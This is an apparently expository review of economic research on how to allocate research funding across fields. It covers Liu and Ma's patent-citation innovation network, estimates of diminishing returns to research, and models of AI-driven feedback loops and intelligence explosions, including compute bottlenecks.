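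Some US fields were still far from their best share. The class that includes semiconductors received only about 55 percent of its best share, and waste management and alternative energy were also short of money. Electronic communication received too much, even though it is the fourth most central class. To identify bottlenecks, the planner therefore needs to know how much each field already gets as well as how central it is. Semiconductors may no longer be short of research money, since these figures predate the CHIPS Act, which subsidises the US chip industry, and the boom in AI chips.

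In the June 2024 draft, Liu and Ma estimate that moving from the 2010 research allocation to the best one would benefit the United States as much as raising consumption by 8.04 percent in every year. For Japan, which has the most efficient allocation in the sample, the figure is 5.64 percent. These gains would come from dividing the same total amount of research differently.

### Why the estimated gain shrank

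Liu and Ma's headline figure has changed a great deal between drafts. The first version, *Innovation Networks and Innovation Policy* (2021), attributed 0.68 percentage points of missing annual US growth to misallocated research. The August 2022 draft estimated a gain of more than 28 percent of consumption. The abstract on the National Bureau of Economic Research website gives 19.6 percent, although the July 2023 draft already gave 8.04 percent. The 28 percent gain was also for a smaller change, becoming as efficient as Japan rather than reaching the best US allocation.

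The likely explanation lies in how the model turns misallocation into lost consumption. For a country that learns nothing from abroad:

ln(1 + gain) = ψ × (κ/ρ) × misallocation

Misallocation here measures how far the actual shares are from the best ones. The new parameter, ψ, is the percentage by which productivity rises when knowledge rises by 1 percent. The 2022 draft had no ψ, which amounts to setting it at 1, and it set both κ and ρ at 0.05, so it multiplied misallocation by 1. The 2024 draft sets ψ at 0.06 and κ at 0.17, which lowers the multiplier to about 0.2. The loss from the same misallocation is therefore about a fifth as large.

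Japan allows a fairer comparison because both drafts report its gain from moving to its own best allocation. That gain fell from 26 percent in the first draft to 5.64 percent in the second. The change in the multiplier alone would have reduced the gain to about 5 percent, so that change accounts for most of the fall.

The newer figure has a better basis because Liu and Ma chose ψ so that total research affects growth about as much as it does in other studies, with a doubling of all research adding about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth. The estimated US gain is still very sensitive to ψ, falling to about 4 percent if ψ is halved and rising to about 17 percent if it is doubled. But ψ does not affect the best share for each field, so the model is more reliable on which fields need money than on how much society would gain from funding them.

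### Learning from other countries

A country can often use discoveries that others have paid for. About 70 percent of the citations in US patents go to other US patents. In Japan, the domestic share rose from 65 percent in 2000 to 77 percent in 2010. In China, South Korea and Germany, it is well below half.

A country that learns mostly from abroad should spend less of its research budget on central fields. Its work on instruments adds little to what its medical researchers learn from foreigners, but its work on medicine still benefits its consumers directly. Liu and Ma account for this by multiplying each weight in the network by the share of citations that go to domestic patents. Each round of spillovers then shrinks further, as it would if the planner were less patient.

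In the two-field example, the best share of effort for instruments is 50 percent in a country that relies entirely on its own knowledge. It falls to 32 percent if 70 percent of the country's knowledge is domestic, and to 12 percent if 30 percent is domestic.

Learning from abroad also reduces the harm from dividing research inefficiently. Germany and South Korea divide their research less efficiently than Japan does, but Liu and Ma estimate that these two countries would gain less than Japan would from fixing the problem, 4.09 percent and 4.24 percent respectively. Russia would gain the most in the sample, at 16.76 percent.

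This is good advice for a single country but not for the world, because somebody has to do the research that everyone else borrows. Liu and Ma describe this problem in their first draft as an incentive to free-ride on fundamental technologies. If every country had a domestic share of 30 percent and acted in its own interest, only 12 percent of scientists would work on instruments. A planner acting for all the countries would want 50 percent, because the world as a whole gets no knowledge from abroad. Liu and Ma don't calculate the best allocation for the real world economy, which would also depend on what each country is good at.

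Free-riding on foreign research is also risky, because access to it depends partly on political relations. A country that expects to lose access has a reason to build up its own central fields beforehand.

### How well do patent citations track knowledge?

Liu and Ma find that in US data, a field produced more patents after the fields it cites had produced more. A rise in patents among the fields that cite it had no such effect. If the fields were only benefiting from the same boom, and not learning from one another, the effect should have appeared in both directions.

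Liu and Ma also use changes in research taxes. When a US state made research cheaper, fields concentrated in that state produced more patents for reasons mostly unrelated to opportunities in other fields. The fields that cite them later produced more patents too. This is good evidence that knowledge flows along citations, but weaker evidence that the exact weights are right. Still, the best shares barely changed when Liu and Ma gave more weight to influential patents or added random errors to the network.

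The larger problem is that patent data miss research that never leads to a patent. Pure mathematics has no patent class of its own, and the spending data come from companies, so they leave out universities and public laboratories. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019) describes a study of 1.2 million patents by Monika Schnitzer and Martin Watzinger, which found that patents that cite scientific articles are worth about 50 percent more than those that don't. Science may not explain the whole gap, since inventions that use it may differ in other ways. Still, a network made only of patents probably leaves out some of the most central fields.

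Later work has started to fill this gap. *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation* (Chen, Liu and Ma, 2025) adds science to the network and examines its economic value. *Spillovers from Science* (Martin, 2026) introduces Science Rank, which follows citations from patents to scientific papers and credits each paper with part of the patents' value. The United States generates the largest spillovers by this measure. But Science Rank uses the private value of patents, while a planner would also count benefits that patent owners can't charge for.

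### When some fields speed up more than others

The formula for the best division of scientists among fields leaves out how productive research is in each and which field is ahead. If AI made medical researchers ten times as productive and did nothing for instrument makers, the best division would stay the same. A field that has fallen far behind likewise gets no priority.

Both results follow from assuming that σ = 1 for the goods people consume and for the knowledge researchers combine. If σ is below 1 for knowledge from different fields, a lagging field becomes a bottleneck for the fields that build on it.

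Suppose medical researchers combine knowledge from the two fields as a harmonic mean (σ = 0.5), and knowledge about instruments has fallen to a tenth of the level of medical knowledge. Medicine's weight on instruments would rise from 0.5 to about 0.91, which in the formula raises the instruments' share of effort from 50 to about 65 percent. If AI speeds up some fields much more than others, a planner should therefore give more effort to the slow fields that supply the fast ones than Liu and Ma's estimates suggest.

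Liu and Ma recognise that weights can change as knowledge grows, but they show that their measure of welfare gains still works as an approximation near a path of steady growth. They also find that the network has been very stable, with a correlation above 0.8 between weights 30 years apart. However, the approximation is least reliable after large changes, and the analysis covers only patents filed before the end of 2014. The network stayed stable through the arrival of the personal computer and the internet and may do so again, but AI that does research itself is a different kind of change.

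A model of firms that choose their own research partners gives another reason for caution. In *The R&D Productivity Puzzle*, Heydari, Kanik and Montoya-Blandón (2025) find that higher average productivity can make society worse off, because firms may form different alliances or the most productive firms may crowd out others. Fields don't choose partners as firms do, but scientists choose whom to work with and what to read, and AI could change those choices.

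### Why growth neither slows nor explodes

Because each row of weights adds up to 1, spillovers exactly offset the growing difficulty of research when all fields advance together. A constant number of scientists then produces constant growth forever. This is equivalent to a difficulty exponent β of zero for the economy as a whole.

The estimate of r that Trammell and Korinek cite, about one third, implies that research does get harder. Adding a difficulty term, h, to the formula accounts for this by changing 1 + ρ/κ to 1 + h + ρ/κ. With ψ at 0.06, an r of one third corresponds to an h of 0.18. The instruments' share in the example then falls from 50 to 43 percent, because later rounds of spillovers add less. The gain from correcting a given misallocation falls by nearly 40 percent.

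Liu and Ma's model assumes a fixed number of scientists, but better AI could add automated researchers to every field. Their formula counts the knowledge that computing passes on to other fields but not the researchers it supplies, so it probably understates the case for AI research.

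## How quickly do returns to research fall?

Economists estimate r by comparing how fast a technology has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. When effort grows at a steady rate, yearly and cumulative effort double equally often, so r is the number of times the technology doubled divided by the number of times effort doubled.

For example, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, or roughly 21 times in total. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculate in *Are ideas getting harder to find?* that keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. An 18-fold rise is about 4.2 doublings, and 21 divided by 4.2 gives an r of 5.

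For the whole US economy, the technology is productivity, meaning output per unit of labour and capital. Effort is research spending divided by the wages of college graduates, which shows how many researchers the money could have hired. From 1930 to 2015 productivity grew by about 1.5 percent a year and effort by 4.3 percent, so r is about 0.35. Productivity growth slowed over the period, even though effort kept rising. The 2017 draft by Bloom and colleagues allows for this, and its figures imply an r of 0.29. At that value, doubling productivity takes almost 11 times as much cumulative research, compared with only 15 percent more for doubling the transistors on a chip.

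### Estimates by field

Bloom and colleagues report β rather than r, and they set λ at 1, so r is 1 divided by their β. The table converts figures from the draft and from Bloom and colleagues' *Online Appendix* (2019):

| Field | Measure of technology | r |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | Transistors per chip | 5 |
| Semiconductor manufacturing | Productivity | About 3 |
| US companies listed on stock markets | Sales, market value, staff or sales per worker | 0.6–1.1 |
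| US agriculture | Productivity | 0.6–0.7 |
| Whole US economy | Productivity | 0.3–0.4 |
| Corn, soybeans and wheat | Yield per acre | 0.14–0.27 |

Cotton doesn't fit the pattern. Its r is 0.4 if we count only research on better seeds, but if we also count research on protecting the crop, each researcher achieved slightly more over time.

Bloom and colleagues give no r for medicine because they measure its output in new drugs or lives saved rather than in percentage growth. They still show that each researcher achieves less. Drug companies' research effort rose ninefold between 1970 and 2014, while the number of new drugs per unit of effort fell to a fifth of its 1970 level, though it had been even lower in 2007. For cancer, the size of the fall depends on how you count research. Progress per scientific publication fell by 0.6 percent a year, and progress per clinical trial by 5.7 percent.

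A planner shouldn't abandon a field just because its researchers achieve less each year. Output per researcher fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, yet chips have the highest r in the table. The decline was so fast because better chips were very valuable, which led the industry to hire many more researchers.

A planner also shouldn't rank fields by r, because r depends on the units used to measure progress. If engineers measured chips by the width of a transistor rather than the number per chip, the same history would give an r of 2.5 instead of 5, because halving the width fits four times as many transistors into the same area. To choose between chips and wheat, the planner has to know what a doubling of each is worth. Trammell and Korinek add that the figure of 5 assumes chip makers learned nothing from other industries, and that if they did learn from them, their own research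 accounts for less of the progress.

### Are ideas really getting harder to find?

Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises productivity by a fixed percentage. A low r could therefore mean that researchers make fewer discoveries, or that discoveries add less to growth than they used to.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) examine these two possibilities separately in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, using Census Bureau records of US firms from 1977 to 2021. They find that firms now get more patents per research dollar than in the 1970s. In the late 1970s, a firm that raised its research spending by 10 percent later got about 2.6 percent more patents, and by the mid-2010s it got 4.8 percent more. They also find that the link between patents and growth hasn't weakened. Firms' growth has slowed for reasons that affect all firms, which might include regulation,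 less competition, or firms learning less from one another.

This is a serious challenge to the claim that ideas are getting harder to find, but it doesn't imply a high r. Even if a research dollar always bought the same number of patents, doubling the stock of patents would require doubling cumulative research spending. In the most recent data, a 10-point rise in the growth of a firm's patent stock is associated with a 3.7-point rise in the growth of its sales per worker. If patents caused all of that rise, and if firms learned nothing from each other, r would be about 0.37, close to the estimate for the whole economy. This rough calculation suggests that Fort and colleagues disagree with Bloom and colleagues more about the cause of slow growth than about the return on research. If the cause is weak competition, for example, the planner should fix that as well as fund research.

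Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object that Bloom and colleagues divide each period's growth by the number of researchers in the same period, although research adds to a stock of knowledge that pays off over many years and gradually loses its value. For example, a wheat variety that resists a fungus becomes less useful once the fungus adapts. Some agricultural research therefore only maintains yields, and they would fall if a planner cut it. The delay matters less for r itself, because if effort grows at a constant rate, a fixed delay leaves the ratio of growth rates unchanged.

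Knowledge may also be losing its value faster. Marginal Revolution's *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) describes a study of US manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, in which the returns to research rose sharply but firms' discoveries went out of date sooner, partly because of competition. When one firm's better drill replaces another's, society gains only the improvement over the old one, so the planner should value some of this research less than the firm does.

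Another revision corrects for a decline in researchers' average ability. Ekerdt and Wu, whose work Trammell and Korinek describe, argue that this average fell as a larger share of the population went into research. After correcting for this, they estimate an r of about 0.6 for the economy, at which doubling productivity takes about three times as much cumulative research, rather than eight or more times as much. This figure is more relevant to AI because a laboratory can run many copies of its best model without lowering average ability.

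### Why the split between λ and β matters

None of these estimates separates the effect of duplicated work (λ) from the effect of ideas getting harder to find (β). The distinction hardly mattered for most of history because research effort grew by only a few percent a year, but it matters a great deal if AI multiplies effort tenfold within months.

Suppose that protein design has a λ of 0.9 and a β of 2.7, while crop breeding has a λ of 0.2 and a β of 0.6. Both then have an r of one third. Breeders have the low λ because they must wait for one generation of plants before crossing the next. Both technologies start at a level of 1 and improve by 5 percent a year. If effort suddenly rises by a factor of m and stays there, the research production function gives:

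(level after t years)^β = 1 + β × 0.05 × m^λ × t

For a tenfold rise in effort, the gains compared with no rise are:

| Time since the rise | Protein design | Crop breeding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 3% |
| 10 years | 81% | 23% |
| 30 years | 101% | 50% |
| Eventually | 115% | 115% |

The ratio r determines how much the extra effort eventually achieves, and λ and β determine how long that takes. A planner who wants results within ten years should put most of the new effort into protein design. Crop breeding needs steady funding that starts early, because breeders can't make good use of a sudden increase.

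To estimate λ on its own, economists need cases where effort changed quickly while the state of knowledge stayed about the same. The patent results of Fort and colleagues come fairly close to this, because they compare changes in spending within firms and adjust for conditions common to all firms in each period. If these results are read as estimates of λ, its value is between about 0.26 and 0.48, so a tenfold rise in spending would bring two to three times as many patents. But firms don't change their spending at random, and patents cover only some ideas.

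AI could also change λ. Trammell and Korinek point out that human research grows by adding separate brains, which can only exchange ideas slowly. Extra computing power can go into one larger system instead, so doubling the effort may involve less duplication.

### A sudden surge of AI researchers

Even a good estimate of λ from the past may not hold for a large surge in research effort. If λ is constant, adding enough researchers can make research go as fast as you like. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) finds this implausible. For example, he says that no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

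Trammell proposes that useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or "parallelization technology", his term for tools that let many researchers work at once. Examples include a simulator that can test hundreds of factory layouts side by side and software that coordinates a team of AI agents. He thinks these tools have usually improved fast enough that researchers were scarcer. If so, the historical data contain almost no information about the limit the tools place on useful research effort.

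Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a field could use five times its current effort, and that better tools raise this limit by 6 percent a year. If effort grows by 4 percent a year, the field never reaches the limit, and economists who study the field will find no sign of it. If AI then raises effort a hundredfold, the field has 20 times as much as it can use. At the old rate of improvement, better tools would take about 50 years to raise the limit to that level.

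AI researchers would probably improve the tools much faster than that. They can also share code and results without years of training, so Trammell expects a large one-time jump in the limit on how many can work together. The long-run result depends on how quickly that limit rises afterward. If it rises at least as fast as research effort, the usual models still hold. If it rises more slowly, progress may accelerate less than those models predict, or settle at a higher but constant rate.

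The argument weakens optimistic forecasts more than pessimistic ones. If AI software has improved more slowly than research effort has grown, a limit on parallel work makes the outlook worse. Even if software has improved faster, we don't know whether a surge in research effort would keep producing gains. This is a reason for planners to devote part of any surge to simulators, faster chips and coordination software, even if these produce no discoveries themselves.

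Trammell suggests an experiment that could separate λ from β. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same amount of time to work on the same problem, such as training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. Because the time is fixed, they could see when extra agents start to duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools delay that point.

### Low-hanging fruit

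The number of AI researchers may also matter less than the difficulty of the ideas they can find. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks apples quickly and cheaply but can't reach the top of the tree. People pick more slowly but can reach every apple. Once the robot has picked all the apples it can reach, running it again or adding another robot of the same height yields no more.

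The best plan is to spend on agents first and then switch to people. Let k be the share of apples within the agents' reach (λ in the original), and let a and h be how fast a dollar spent on agents or on people finds the apples each can reach. The planner should stop paying for agents after spending:

(1/a) × ln[k(a − h) / ((1 − k)h)]

This applies if ka is greater than h. Otherwise agents aren't worth using at all.

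Suppose a laboratory has $10 million to improve a program. Agents can reach half of the possible improvements and find them ten times as fast per dollar as people do. With each million dollars, people find about a tenth of the remaining improvements.

| How the laboratory spends $10 million | Share of improvements found |
|---|---|
| All on agents | 50% |
| All on people | 63% |
| $2.2 million on agents, then $7.8 million on people | 75% |
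| Agents ten times faster: $0.5 million, then $9.5 million on people | 81% |
| Agents that reach 90%: $4.4 million, then $5.6 million on people | 94% |

Greater reach helps much more than greater speed, and it is the only change in the table that justifies spending more on agents. Benjamin Jones's model leads to a similar conclusion about breadth and depth.

In this model, each new generation of AI brings a burst of progress, after which people continue at their old rate from a better starting point. In most other models of automated research, better AI speeds up progress permanently. If this model is right, past data on human research would be a poor guide to what agents can do, because people keep getting the same r while the returns to agents shrink towards zero until better AI arrives. A planner should therefore give agents a large share of the budget just after each new release and move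 money back to people as the easy improvements run out.

Cunningham and Shetty have some evidence for this from early 2026. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent work for two days on training a small language model. It tried about 700 changes, of which about 20 helped, and together those made training about 11 percent faster. In a public contest to train NanoGPT quickly, a new training method invented by people cut the time by 21 percent, while two of the AI contributions each saved about 1 percent. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that agents in March 2026 could match between a week and a month of a professional's work. Each new model makes that estimate out of date, and if models improve often enough, the separate bursts will look like smooth acceleration.

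The model also leaves out the compute that experiments need and the possibility that human discoveries open up new easy improvements for agents. Tadepalli objects that the model treats AI labour as unlimited, so it can't show what happens when AI becomes cheaper to run.

### Why estimates for AI software disagree

For AI software, the usual measure of technology is efficiency, or how much work a given amount of compute can do. An r above 1 could let AI progress accelerate by itself, although *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that feedback from other fields and from a richer economy also affects whether progress accelerates.

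Most published estimates are well above the figure for the whole economy and well below the one for chips. Those Tadepalli collects are 0.83 for chess programs, about 1.2 for image recognition, 1.89 for language models, and between 1 and 4 in a review of several kinds of AI. Tadepalli's own estimate is 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. To get it, Tadepalli divides efficiency growth of 0.92 a year by growth in research staff of 0.86 a year. Both are logarithmic rates, equal to annual increases of about 2.5-fold and 2.4-fold.

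The largest disagreement is over how fast efficiency has improved. Tadepalli's 0.92 combines four measures, and each one on its own would give a different r:

| Measure of efficiency | Improvement per year | r |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running a model that reaches a set score on science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Compute needed to train a language model to a set standard | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Compute needed to train an image classifier to a set standard | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
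| Language-model training, without gains that depend on scale | 1.1-fold | 0.10 |

The last row is so low because many improvements save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Tadepalli uses, account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and all but a factor of about 2.6 came from such improvements. If companies couldn't keep building larger models, they might get far less from the same research. So the estimates from a period of rapid growth in compute may be too high for a planner whose supply of chips is fixed.

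Research input is also hard to measure. Tadepalli counts staff, but AI researchers also use compute for their experiments. If that compute had quadrupled every year and mattered as much as staff, effort would have grown by about 1.12 a year instead of 0.86, and r would be 0.82. Other fields have similar problems. The r for agriculture falls from about 0.65 to 0.37 when Bloom and colleagues count research spending worldwide instead of only in the United States, though the years differ slightly. The estimate for chips depends heavily on whether it includes Intel's spending, according to the blog Nintil, which raises the possibility that Intel became worse at research.

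Measures of progress can also miss improvements in quality. Tests with a fixed standard measure how much more efficiently AI can do things it could already do, but they miss new abilities. Tadepalli deals with this by separately measuring how many research tasks AI can do. But if AI became better than any person at choosing which research to pursue, his model would count this only as greater efficiency at a task AI could already do. In medicine, a count of new drugs gives a cure for a common cancer the same weight as a slightly better allergy pill. If AI helps researchers find fewer but much better drugs, that count would show returns falling when they were rising.

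## When should AI research come before other fields?

The case for funding AI research first is that better AI supplies extra research labour to every field that can use it, including AI research itself. Unlike a better microscope, which helps biologists but doesn't build the next microscope, a better AI model can analyse a biologist's data and also write the code that trains its successor.

Suppose a planner has a fixed stock of chips and ten years to make as much medical progress as possible. The chips can either do medical research or make AI more efficient, and each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much medical research afterwards. If the planner switches the chips from AI to medicine only once, the best time to switch depends on how fast AI research raises efficiency and on whether medicine has a bottleneck. In the last two columns of the table, medical progress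 is the harmonic mean (σ = 0.5) of the chips' work and a fixed amount of laboratory work. The totals are relative to using the chips for medicine for all ten years.

| AI efficiency doubles every | Years on AI first, no bottleneck | Total medical progress | Years on AI first, laboratory bottleneck | Total medical progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8.6 | 54 times | 2.1 | 1.28 times |
| 2 years | 7.1 | 3.4 times | 1.8 | 1.07 times |
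| 5 years | 2.8 | 1.06 times | 0 | no gain |

AI research should come first if it is fast and other fields can use what it produces. When laboratory work limits progress in medicine, even yearly doublings justify only about two years of AI research, and the gain is 28 percent instead of 54-fold. A real planner would divide the chips rather than switch them all at once, but the same two conditions would apply. The example also assumes a fixed doubling time. If AI research speeds itself up, each doubling could take less time than the last, and the case for putting AI research first would be much stronger.

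### How the feedback loops combine

In a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Davidson and colleagues model several research fields in which progress or automation in one field makes research in others more productive. This creates a technological feedback loop in which better software adds AI researchers, who improve both software and chips, which adds more AI researchers. The model also includes an economic loop, in which AI raises output and society spends part of the extra output on more research. Diminishing returns to ideas work against both loops. If the loops together are strong enough to overcome them, growth becomes explosive, meaning the growth rate keeps rising.

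A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the loops add up. Suppose AI does all software research, r for software is 0.8, and the supply of AI labour rises by 1 percent. Software eventually becomes 0.8 percent more efficient, which is equivalent to another 0.8 percent of AI labour. The next round adds 0.64 percent, and the gains keep shrinking toward zero.

Now suppose AI also does 5 percent of chip research, where r has been about 5. The original 1 percent of extra AI labour raises chip research effort by 0.05 percent and chip performance by 0.25 percent. Software and chips together now return 1.05 percent, so each round is larger than the last. In general, this version accelerates if the following sum, taken over all the fields that improve AI, is greater than 1:

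r × share of the field's research that AI does

Davidson and colleagues get a similar result from a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. When AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, the simulation reaches a singularity within six years, meaning that its equations give infinite growth. In reality, physical limits would slow progress before then. The researchers find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result as long as AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

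The simulation assumes more automation than AI companies have achieved. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems, which speeds up its work, but that no system can yet design and develop its successor by itself.

Automating a little research outside software can matter more than improving software research further. In the simplified example, having AI do one more percentage point of chip research adds 0.05 to the sum. Raising r for software by the same 0.05 would require getting about 6 percent more from all software research. A planner should therefore put some AI researchers and engineers to work on automating chip design, even if software research seems to be going well. Fields that make chips cheaper or more plentiful, such as optics, materials science and power engineering, also deserve more money than their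 direct benefits to consumers would justify.

### How strong is the software loop now?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate the strength of the software loop from three numbers. They set r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. On their figures, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score of AI's abilities. They estimate from engineers' reports that each point has made AI research about 9 percent more productive since coding agents appeared.

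Doubling efficiency therefore raises research effort by about half, but the next doubling requires twice the effort, so the loop can't sustain itself. It could sustain itself if each point raised research productivity by about 15 percent. Cunningham and colleagues think that figure has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Their conclusion is sensitive to how fast algorithms have improved. One estimate they list is tenfold a year rather than threefold. With research effort still tripling, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, below the current 9 percent. But research effort may have grown faster than they assume, which would lower r and raise the threshold. They quote OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents rose a hundredfold in six months.

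A feedback loop should affect the budget even if it can't sustain itself. At 9 percent a point, each gain in efficiency leads to a further gain about 0.59 times as large, so the total is about 2.4 times the original gain. A planner who ignored the feedback would undervalue software research by more than half.

The economic loop is harder to measure. Cunningham and colleagues point out that it can operate inside a single company even if the wider economy hardly changes, because a company with better models earns more and can buy more chips. But AI companies pay for much of their research with investors' money rather than revenue, so for now the loop depends partly on what investors expect and could weaken quickly if they lost confidence.

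### Software, chips or chip factories?

In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares three feedback loops through which AI could improve AI. It presents its figures as rough guesses for a scenario in which AI already does all the relevant work and neither regulation nor other human choices slow it down.

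| Loop | What AI does | r | Chance that the loop accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms, training data and other software | About 1 | 50% |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips | About 4, or lower near physical limits | 65% |
| Chip production | Builds more chips, with the help of robots | Above 1 | 80% |
| Software and chip technology together | | Sum of the two | 75% |
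| All three together | | Sum of the three | 90% |

Forethought arrives at an r of 4 for chip technology by adjusting a historical value of about 5. It lowers this to 3 because human thinking makes up only about 60 percent of what goes into chip research, doubles it to 6 because better chips also make it possible to train more capable models, and then lowers it to 4 because the easiest improvements run out. Accounting for experts' warnings about physical limits would lower it further. The adjustments are large compared with the evidence for them, but r would stay above 1 even if the final figure were halved.

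The argument about chip production is simpler. If robots can do all the work of building robots and chip factories, doubling the number of robots doubles how many of both they can build. That gives an r of 1 before counting any improvement in the robots. Scarce raw materials could lower r, though Forethought argues that new technology has more than made up for such shortages in the past.

The loops more likely to accelerate are also slower to start. A company can install better software on its existing chips almost immediately, but a better chip design helps only after factories have made the new chips, and building a factory takes years. A planner who wanted fast progress would therefore put software first but fund chip design and robotics from the beginning, so that their results arrive before software research slows down.

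Funding all three loops limits the harm if one of them disappoints, but all three could fail together. Forethought notes that they will all be weak if extra intelligence does little for research because experiments or other slow steps hold it back. The best protection against that is to keep funding research outside AI, including the experiments that AI can't replace.

### AI has to improve in two ways at once

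Tadepalli divides AI progress, treated above as a single quantity, into efficiency and capability (the share of AI research tasks that AI can do). He finds that a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating without more chips or human researchers, requires both to improve fast enough, because more of one can't make up for too little of the other.

His formula for research output shows why. In the table, people alone would produce 1 unit of research, and σ between tasks is 0.5:

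| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour for each unit of human labour | Research output |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 3.6 |
| 50% | 100 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 10 | 11 |
| 99% | 10 | 11 |
| 90% | 100 | 55 |

When AI can do half of the tasks, ten times as much AI labour adds only 9 percent to output, because people do the other half and can't keep up. Raising AI's share of tasks from 50 to 90 percent triples output. Raising it further to 99 percent adds almost nothing, because the AI labour is spread too thinly and efficiency becomes the bottleneck.

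Tadepalli calculates separate returns for progress in efficiency and in capability. The efficiency return is r for AI software. The capability return is calculated the same way, but it counts doublings of the maximum research that people and AI could produce together with unlimited AI labour. This maximum is limited by the tasks only people can do, so it rises as AI takes over more of them. Research eventually accelerates only if both returns are above 1, and the lower return determines how strongly it accelerates.

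Tadepalli estimates AI capability using its time horizon. An AI with a one-hour time horizon succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The evaluation group METR found that the time horizon on its software and research tasks has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of this growth to better software and the rest to more compute. He counts only the software part because the model holds the stock of chips fixed. He calculates from the mix of short and long tasks in METR's tests that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before.

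This gives capability returns of 3.45, with a 95 percent interval from 0.60 to 8.22. Efficiency returns are still 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). Capability returns therefore seem to be above the threshold, while efficiency returns are close to it.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from the range that published evidence supports:

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
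| Both returns above 1, so an explosion occurs | 49% |
| Only capability returns above 1 | 37% |
| Only efficiency returns above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against reading 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. His finding about the bottleneck is more reliable, since efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80 percent of simulations. The speed of efficiency progress matters more than any other input. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

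Tadepalli suggests that governments that want to slow AI down could target efficiency returns. At his central estimate, lowering them by about 6 percent would be enough to prevent an explosion, however fast capability improved. A planner who wanted faster progress would instead fund work that makes models cheaper to run.

But this advice is about the long run. A laboratory whose AI can do only half of its research tasks would gain more now from extending the AI to new tasks, as the first rows of the research-output table show. The planner needs to find out which of the two is limiting research now, and expect the answer to change.

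### Can AI researchers make up for a lack of experiments?

Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, such as training a small model to test a new method, though he names it as one of the largest possible bottlenecks. If extra researchers can make up for having fewer experiments, for example by designing better ones, a fixed stock of chips may not hold research back. If they can't, a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

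In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) try to measure how easily AI companies can replace researchers with compute, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. The more easily a company can replace researchers with compute, the more its compute per researcher should rise in response, and σ measures the size of that response. If compute per researcher rises by 2 percent when researchers become 1 percent more expensive relative to compute, σ is 2.

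Whitfill and Wu's basic version gives a σ of 2.58, which means that compute and researchers can easily substitute for each other. Their alternative version measures experiments relative to the size of the company's leading models, since testing ideas for a large model may require large experiments. This version gives a σ of −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

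The results differ because the price of a unit of compute fell, while experiments close to the size of the leading models became more expensive as those models grew.

If σ is above 1, an intelligence explosion can occur in Whitfill and Wu's model whenever r is above 1. If σ is below 1, it can occur only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances (a negative β), which they consider fairly implausible.

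Neither estimate is strong enough to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. In the alternative version, this assumption means the number of large experiments never changes, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The true ratio may also be very different, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't affect the estimates if the true ratio stayed the same every year, but there is little reason to think it did.

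The higher estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu use only data from 2020 onwards, with a margin of error that includes values below 1. It falls to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but it is below 1, the threshold that matters in their model. The alternative version gives values near or below zero in all these checks. Overall, the evidence weakly suggests that experiments are a bottleneck, since there are only 27 observations and many of the inputs are estimated.

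Even if σ is below 1, better software may relieve the bottleneck by reducing the compute each experiment needs. If a new training method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given quality, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that quality. Software progress then increases both inputs, and research can accelerate even though neither can replace the other. This doesn't work if every experiment has to match the size of the leading models and those models grow as fast as efficiency improves. A planner could avoid that problem by holding the size of the leading models steady for a while and using the efficiency gains to run more experiments.

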